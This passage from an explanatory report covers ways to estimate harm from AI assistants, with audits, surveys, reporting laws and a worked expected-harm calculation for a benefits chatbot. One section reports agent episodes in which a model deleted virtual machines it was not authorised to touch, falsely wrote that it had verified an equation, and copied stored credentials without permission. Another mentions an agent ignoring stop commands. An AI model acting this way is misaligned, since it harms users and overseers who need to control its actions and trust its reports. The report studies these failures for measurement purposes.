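Researchers can avoid most of these problems by checking every document instead of waiting for complaints. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched large indexes of academic work for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

Some real references will always fail such a search because of odd formatting or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references without a match before language models came into wide use, when it was stable, and treated the increase since then as invented references. This method estimates how many references were invented, but doesn't identify which ones. By August 2025, the increase came to between 0.21% and 1.91% of references in the four collections they studied. They estimate that the collections gained about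 147,000 invented references in 2025, and consider this a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models invented 20% to 91% of the references they were asked for. Comparing that rate with the audit's wouldn't give the share of invented references that authors catch, since people still find many of their references without AI. But the audit does measure how many get past later checks. On one preprint server, 78.8% of the invented references got past the moderators, who weren't specifically looking for them. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the version a journal published.

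The audit found about 60 times as many invented references in one year as Charlotin has found court cases in total. The audit includes errors that nobody had noticed, while Charlotin's count depends on a judge writing about them, so the gap doesn't show that scientists are more careless than lawyers. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, so a similar audit of court filings may be feasible. It would give an error rate in use, but somebody would still have to find out what harm each invented citation caused.

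### Asking people whether AI has harmed them

Surveys can reach people who never complained. In August 2026, Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported a British poll in which 23% of AI users said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. The problems included embarrassment (30%), financial loss (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). The poll came from Uswitch, a commercial price-comparison service, and the report gives no sample size or method.

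The 23% figure for "AI users" probably applies to people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, not to everyone who uses AI. The report equates 18% of British adults with nearly 10 million people, which implies about 55 million adults. In the poll, 43% of adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 23% of that group would be about 5.4 million people, or about one adult in ten. That is consistent with the headline figure of over 5 million people harmed.

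The 23% is also the share of people who have ever had a problem, not the chance of a problem per answer. If each person had received 300 answers, all equally risky, a risk of about 1 in 1,150 per answer would give 23% of them at least one problem. With 30 answers each, the risk would have to be about 1 in 115. An estimator who doesn't know how much people use the assistant can't tell which of these risks is closer to the truth.

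Self-reports can understate or overstate harm. People can't report a loss that they never connected with the assistant, such as a benefit they didn't claim because the assistant told them they weren't eligible. Others may blame the assistant for a decision they would have made anyway. The published results also give no baseline, such as how often advice from friends or search engines causes problems. A more useful survey would take a random sample of adults, ask about a fixed period such as the past month, record how often each person used an assistant, and ask the same questions about other sources of advice. Interviewers could then follow up a few of the reported harms to check whether the assistant's answer was wrong.

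### When the assistant acts for itself

An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer instead of only giving advice, so the user may have no chance to notice a mistake before it does damage. In the formula, the chance of acting on an error is therefore close to 100%, and noticing the error helps only if the user is watching or can undo the result.

OpenAI describes several such episodes in its system card for GPT-5.6, all from internal use. In one, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

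In another episode, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When challenged, the model found that the program had been given the expected answer. In a third episode, without the user's authorisation, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, though it describes the absolute rate as low. It warns that the results don't directly measure risk for the public, because its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which may make the model more persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse in a separate test of whether models overwrite a user's changes, avoiding this 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5.

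OpenAI found these episodes with an automated monitor that checks its internal use of the model, including the model's written reasoning. Nobody had to file a report, and the company knows how many tasks the monitor covered, so it can calculate a rate, which the public can rarely do. The AI Incident Database has an entry from February 2026 about an agent that reportedly tried to delete emails despite commands to stop. The emails belonged to a director of AI alignment at Meta, who was probably much better placed than most people to recognise the failure and get it reported.

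### Harms that involve no wrong answer

An assistant can harm someone without making a factual mistake, for example by agreeing with a user's delusions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe another such harm, emotional overdependence, in which people form inappropriate attachments to a chatbot that may displace human relationships. Every factual claim in these conversations could be true, so a tested error rate would not reflect the harm.

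Incident databases record some of the worst cases, such as a mid-2026 entry alleging that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt. Most of these entries are allegations from lawsuits and news stories, and it is hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Slower harms are even less visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence rarely produces a single event to report. Every incident in the study reached the databases through a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, and none includes a child's own account.

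Developers test for some of these harms separately. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, OpenAI judged 95.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies acceptable on emotional reliance, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, at 85.6% compared with 86.8%. These tests check replies against OpenAI's rules and don't measure whether users become dependent. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who use the assistant less or not at all.

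### What driverless cars have that assistants lack

The latest batch in the AI Incident Database includes at least six incidents involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. One car reportedly entered a flooded road and was swept away, and another obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A reader who saw only this list might conclude that the cars are unusually dangerous.

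Waymo publishes its own analyses of how often its cars are in injury crashes per mile, and reports a far lower rate than for human drivers. These analyses wouldn't include a blocked ambulance unless there was also a crash. But they have the three things that an estimate of harm needs: a count of harmful events, a measure of exposure, and a baseline.

Developers of AI assistants know the exposure, but hardly anyone systematically records the harm. A car crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas bad advice about a benefit claim may leave no trace. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their strongest class of evidence, but for most harms from AI they have to combine partial sources.

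The law does little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues list the duties to report AI incidents that existed in May 2026:

- The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many ordinary harms.
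- California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require public disclosure. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow.

American securities law also requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents. In half of the incidents, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. The filings also describe risks in words, without giving the number of uses or the number of people harmed.

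These duties all concern individual incidents or general risks, so none of them supplies a denominator. The most promising provisions are the EU's separate monitoring rules, which already require companies to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release but don't specify a method. Regulators could ask for the number of conversations of each kind, such as those about medication, and the results of checking a random sample.

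Organisations that use assistants could start collecting data without waiting for regulators. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends gathering audit data from such organisations and logging near misses, which are failures that someone catches in time. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses. A law firm could record how many documents its staff draft with an assistant, check every citation in a random sample, and note which errors the lawyers had already corrected. The firm could then estimate its own exposure, error rate in use and noticing rate, even if no one has been harmed.

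## Calculating expected harm for one assistant

The caseworker experiment by Gosciak and colleagues provides most of the inputs for a full estimate. Suppose caseworkers ask a benefits chatbot 10,000 questions a month, and it is as accurate as Nava's real chatbot, which got 85% of the test questions right when given answer options and 76% without them. The 76% figure is probably closer to its accuracy in real use.

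### Wrong answers caused and prevented

On the 35 questions that came with both right and wrong suggestions, accuracy was 38.0% unaided, 18.5% with a wrong suggestion, and 72.9% with a correct one. On average, each wrong suggestion therefore causes 0.380 − 0.185 = 0.195 extra wrong answers, and each correct one prevents 0.729 − 0.380 = 0.349.

| Per 10,000 questions | Chatbot 85% accurate | Chatbot 76% accurate |
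|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500 | 10,000 × 0.24 = 2,400 |
| Correct suggestions | 10,000 × 0.85 = 8,500 | 10,000 × 0.76 = 7,600 |
| Wrong answers caused | 1,500 × 0.195 = 293 | 2,400 × 0.195 = 468 |
| Wrong answers prevented | 8,500 × 0.349 = 2,967 | 7,600 × 0.349 = 2,652 |
| Net reduction in wrong answers | 2,674 | 2,184 |

Without the chatbot, caseworkers would get 6,200 of these questions wrong, so it helps a lot at either level of accuracy. On the easy questions, however, a wrong suggestion causes an average of 0.750 − 0.297 = 0.453 wrong answers, while a correct one prevents only 0.854 − 0.750 = 0.104.

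| Per 10,000 easy questions | Chatbot 85% accurate | Chatbot 76% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caused | 1,500 × 0.453 = 680 | 2,400 × 0.453 = 1,087 |
| Wrong answers prevented | 8,500 × 0.104 = 884 | 7,600 × 0.104 = 790 |
| Net effect | 204 fewer wrong answers | 297 more wrong answers |

The estimate changes sign because the break-even accuracy for easy questions, 81%, lies between 85% and 76%. But those two figures are averages over all the test questions, and the chatbot may well do better on the ones people find easy. If it gets more than 81% of those right when caseworkers ask in their own words, it still helps.

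### Rechecking the inputs

The study's appendix also estimates effects across all 89 test questions, where a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 30.5 points and a correct one raises it by 29.7. With these figures, an 85%-accurate chatbot would cause 458 wrong answers and prevent 2,525. But the 30.5-point loss is misleading because only the 35 harder questions ever came with a wrong suggestion. It compares people's accuracy on those questions (18.5%) with unaided accuracy on the whole test (49.0%). The 19.5-point loss compares accuracy with and without a wrong suggestion on the same harder questions.

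Leaving out caseworkers who failed the attention check makes the result for the easy questions worse. Those who passed were right 78.7% of the time alone, 87.9% with a correct suggestion and 23.9% with a wrong one. At 85% accuracy, the chatbot would then cause 1,500 × 0.548 = 822 wrong answers and prevent 8,500 × 0.092 = 782, a slight net harm of 40 more wrong answers even at the higher accuracy. There were only four easy questions, so the difference between 204 fewer wrong answers and 40 more deserves little weight.

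Sampling error is also large. Nava's chatbot answered only 89 questions, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way on the 85% and 9 on the 76%. Even if the 85% is exactly right, the estimate of 293 wrong answers caused could range from about 220 to 370, based on the study's standard errors.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that caseworkers keep relying on the chatbot as much as they did in the experiment. If they instead came to accept every suggestion from the 76%-accurate chatbot, it would cause 2,400 × 0.38 = 912 wrong answers, nearly twice as many as before, but prevent 7,600 × 0.62 = 4,712. More reliance would reduce the total number of wrong answers but increase the harm from the chatbot's mistakes, so whether it is good overall depends on how severe those mistakes are.

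Feedback could change how much the caseworkers rely on a chatbot, as it did for the students Jones and colleagues studied. An office that sees the results of its clients' applications might rely more on a good chatbot, and less on a bad one, than these caseworkers did.

The calculation also assumes that results from 35 test questions apply to daily work. Caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled situations they see with clients. Benefit experts had picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, so a real chatbot's mistakes may be easier to catch. The estimate counts errors in caseworkers' answers, so it already reflects whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes, but not whether clients act on the answers. If clients act on 60% of the guidance they get, an estimator should multiply both the caused and the prevented errors by 0.6, which shrinks the total without changing its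 sign.

### Adding severity

A client who gets a wrong answer about which pay stub to bring may have to make a second trip, but a wrong answer about eligibility may persuade a family not to apply, and they could lose months of food benefits.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that scoring answers as right or wrong hides such differences. They had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs for the same statistical task. Three didn't run and eight did about as well as mid-ranking human experts, but two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Errors that large are easy to spot. Another program was typically off by about three standard deviations, which is still a terrible result, but a hurried reader might miss it.

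People seem to catch big errors more often. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts detected 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If harm is proportional to the size of the error and only undetected errors cause harm, the expected harm per error rises only from 2 × 0.71 = 1.42 to 4 × 0.45 = 1.80 as the error doubles from two points to four. An estimate should therefore use a separate noticing rate for each level of severity where possible.

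Severity can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. In this invented example, 2,000 of the 10,000 questions concern basic eligibility, and caseworkers respond to suggestions on these as they did on the easy test questions. The other 8,000 concern paperwork, and caseworkers respond as they did on the hard test questions. Chatbot A gets 76% of each kind right. Chatbot B gets 90% of the eligibility questions right but only 70% of the paperwork questions, so its overall error rate is 26%, compared with 24% for Chatbot A.

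For example, caseworkers using chatbot A would get 2,000 × (1 − 0.76 × 0.854 − 0.24 × 0.297) = 559 eligibility questions wrong. The table rounds only the final results.

| Wrong answers per month | No chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 500 | 559 | 403 |
| Paperwork | 6,208 | 3,630 | 3,892 |
| Total, all errors equal | 6,708 | 4,190 | 4,295 |
| Total, eligibility errors count 10 times | 11,208 | 9,224 | 7,926 |
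| Total, eligibility errors count 50 times | 31,208 | 31,598 | 24,062 |

A is better if all errors are equally bad. Switching to B removes 156 eligibility errors and adds 262 paperwork errors, so B is better if an eligibility error is more than about 1.7 times (262 ÷ 156) as bad as a paperwork error. A is worse than no chatbot only if an eligibility error is more than about 43 times as bad. The choice between two assistants can therefore depend on fairly small differences in severity, even when both are clearly better than no chatbot.

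A weight of 50 is plausible. If a paperwork error costs a client $20 in time and bus fares, and a discouraged family goes without $200 a month for five months, the family's loss is $1,000, or 50 times as much. People will disagree about such figures, so it helps to publish the weight at which the decision changes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a similar threshold for time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but allows three extra errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

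The weights also depend on whose losses count. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes new rules for SNAP, the American food benefits program. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or higher must pay at least 5% of benefit costs. A state near that threshold may give small overpayments a lot of weight. A family that never applies receives no payment, so its loss doesn't enter the error rate.

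### When fewer errors mean more unnoticed errors

For the same number of uses, unnoticed errors rise after an improvement if

new share missed ÷ old share missed > old error rate ÷ new error rate

If the error rate halves, the share of errors users miss has to more than double for the number of missed errors to rise. For example, users who miss 30% of 40 errors miss 12, and users who miss 65% of 20 errors miss 13. This can happen only if users missed less than half of the errors before. Total harm also depends on the chance that users act on a missed error and on the average severity. It rises if the combined increase in the share missed, the chance of acting and the severity outweighs the fall in errors.

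Improving the chatbot's accuracy from 76% to 85% couldn't lead these caseworkers to give more wrong answers after wrong suggestions. With the weaker chatbot, they give a wrong answer after 2,400 × 0.815 = 1,956 wrong suggestions. The better one makes only 1,500 wrong suggestions, so the total would fall even if caseworkers gave a wrong answer after every one.

Careful checkers are in a different position. Lijo models a worker who spends V minutes checking a draft that contains an error with probability q. The chance of missing an error that is there is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Fixing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The worker picks V to minimise

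V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ)c

At the best V, one more minute of checking saves exactly one minute of expected cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q e^(−V/κ) = κ ÷ (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts with a missed error, and the right side doesn't contain q. So as long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate assistant doesn't reduce that share. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the worker misses an error in 0.85% of drafts whether the assistant errs in 10% or 5% of them. When the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the worker spends about 3.5 minutes less checking each draft and misses 17% of the errors instead of 8.5%.

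Trusting the assistant too much then lets more errors through. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% but the worker believes it has fallen to 2.5%, missed errors double to 1.7% of drafts. In Lijo's test of an AI reviewer, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, and in none when given the true rate. That experiment doesn't show how people behave. The model also assumes workers know roughly how accurate their assistant is, which the caseworkers didn't.

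Workload can have a similar effect without any misplaced trust. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, reviewers with a backlog let more moderately risky drafts through unchecked. If a chatbot leads an office to take on more clients, caseworkers could miss more errors even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

### Which input to measure next

Varying one input at a time shows which uncertainties matter most. The table starts from chatbot A with eligibility errors given a weight of 10, where the net benefit is 11,208 − 9,224 = 1,984 weighted errors prevented per month. The accuracy range comes from the 9-point sampling margin, and the other ranges are illustrative guesses.

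| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net benefit over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's accuracy | 76% | 67% to 85% | 589 to 3,379 |
| Share of questions about eligibility | 20% | 5% to 50% | 2,913 to 127 |
| Weight of an eligibility error | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2,459 to −390 |
| Gain from a correct eligibility suggestion | 10.4 points | 5 to 15 points | 1,163 to 2,683 |
| Loss from a wrong eligibility suggestion | 45.3 points | 35 to 55 points | 2,478 to 1,518 |

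The first three inputs matter about equally. Accuracy and the mix of questions should be measured first, because one random sample of real questions measures both. With 400 questions, the margin of error on each would be about 4 percentage points, and the spread in net benefit due to accuracy would shrink from about 2,800 to 1,200. The weight would then be the largest source of uncertainty, and estimating it more precisely would require finding out what happens to clients who get wrong advice.

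Changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Neither 67% accuracy nor a 50% share of eligibility questions makes chatbot A harmful by itself, but together they turn its benefit into a net harm of about 2,600 weighted errors a month. An estimator should at least test the bad ends of the most important ranges together.

Chohlas-Wood gives a fuller example from the same benefits program, using simulations to compare ways of choosing cases for a second check. Reviewing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The combined method kept its advantage when the simulations varied review times, the AI's detection rate and how often reviewers fixed the errors they looked at, so the conclusion depends less on any one guess. But the results are still simulated, and no AI system has been shown to detect the 80% of visible errors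 assumed in the main simulation.

### Checking the estimate against real use

Raman and colleagues, who divided up the gap in the Oxford trial, propose that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a short list of factual questions about how the test works. The test's designers answer the questions once. Anyone planning to use the assistant then marks which answers hold in their own setting. A card for the benefits test might look like this:

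| Question | The benefits test | Does it hold in the office? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | GPT-4 drafted them from common government errors, and auditors revised them | Partly; only about half resemble daily work |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Often not; clients leave things out |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | No; caseworkers can ask follow-up questions |
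| Is the chatbot's answer the final decision? | Yes, for the 85% and 76% figures | No; the caseworker decides |
| What outcome does it measure? | Correct answers | No; clients need the right benefits |

Raman and colleagues haven't yet tested whether these cards improve anyone's decisions. The cards also don't show how much each mismatch matters, so their second proposal, staged evaluation, sets out an order for finding out. For this chatbot, the stages would be:

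1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real questions and conversations.
3. Measure how far accuracy drops on them, and fix the causes of any large drop.
4. Rank the remaining assumptions about what people do with the answers, using existing studies where there are any.
5. Test the most important ones in a user study or a randomised trial.

They expect critics to call this too expensive, and reply that the early stages need only a few samples. A few samples will reveal a drop of 20 points but not one of 3, and none of the stages is good at finding rare, severe mistakes.

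A user study for the fifth stage can be small. Thirty caseworkers could each answer 40 eligibility questions, split evenly between those with no suggestion, those with a correct suggestion and those with one of the chatbot's own mistakes. That gives 400 answers per condition and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The results would replace the least reliable input in the estimate, which currently comes from four questions. The study should use invented clients so that nobody loses benefits because of a planted error.

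Random audits of real answers come next, and SNAP already has a good model for them. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, reread their files and interview them again. Auditors of a chatbot could draw a random sample of its answers, have an expert mark them, and ask the caseworkers what they told the clients. A few months later, the auditors would contact the clients to find out whether they applied and what they received. The sample has to be drawn from the chatbot's answers because a list of people receiving benefits leaves out anyone who was discouraged from applying by bad advice.

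Auditors could check more of the answers likely to do lasting damage, then correct for the oversampling. *AI Mismatches* (2025) suggests sorting errors by how easy they are to detect and how much effort they take to deal with. Wrongly telling someone they don't qualify is hard to detect and takes a lot of effort to deal with.

AI graders are a risky substitute for expert markers because they can overlook missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for this weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none made the judges good enough to use. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages also did poorly, catching only a quarter to a third of planted errors, though they caught omissions about as often as false statements. Auditors should mark answers against a checklist of what a complete answer contains, and the organisers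 should plant a few known errors to measure how many the auditors miss.

An audit still can't show which wrong answers caseworkers would have given without the chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, the office can first release it to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and audit both halves, without telling the auditors who had it. If the chatbot is 76% accurate, we estimate that caseworkers who have it will get 60% of questions right, compared with 38% for the others. About 100 audited answers from each half should be enough to detect a difference that large. On easy questions, we estimate 72% with the chatbot and 75% without it, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,500 answers from each half. The trial could therefore confirm the overall benefit long before it could rule out harm on easy questions.

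### Common mistakes

Several mistakes leave a recognisable trace when an estimator compares the calculation with an audit. The figures below are for the 76%-accurate chatbot.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Assuming caseworkers will be as accurate as the chatbot | The estimate is 76% correct answers, but audits find about 60% |
| Blaming the chatbot for every wrong answer that follows a wrong suggestion | The estimate is 1,956 errors caused instead of 468, and a group without the chatbot makes many of the same errors |
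| Multiplying by a noticing rate that the input already includes | Audits find much more harm than the estimate |
| Using one average for all kinds of question | The total looks good, but results for some kinds of question get worse |
| Treating a score for the assistant's behavior as a rate of harm | Follow-up with users finds a very different rate |

The last mistake is tempting because behavior scores are easy to produce. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play users in 48,540 conversations and an AI judge to score the replies. The ten models tested avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. The researchers wrote the scenarios to test for those behaviors, and no real person took part in the conversations, so the other 46.9% is not an estimate of how often real conversations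 would hurt someone. Experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which supports the scoring but doesn't show how the behavior affects people. The researchers say that evaluations must eventually connect such behavior to measured effects on users.
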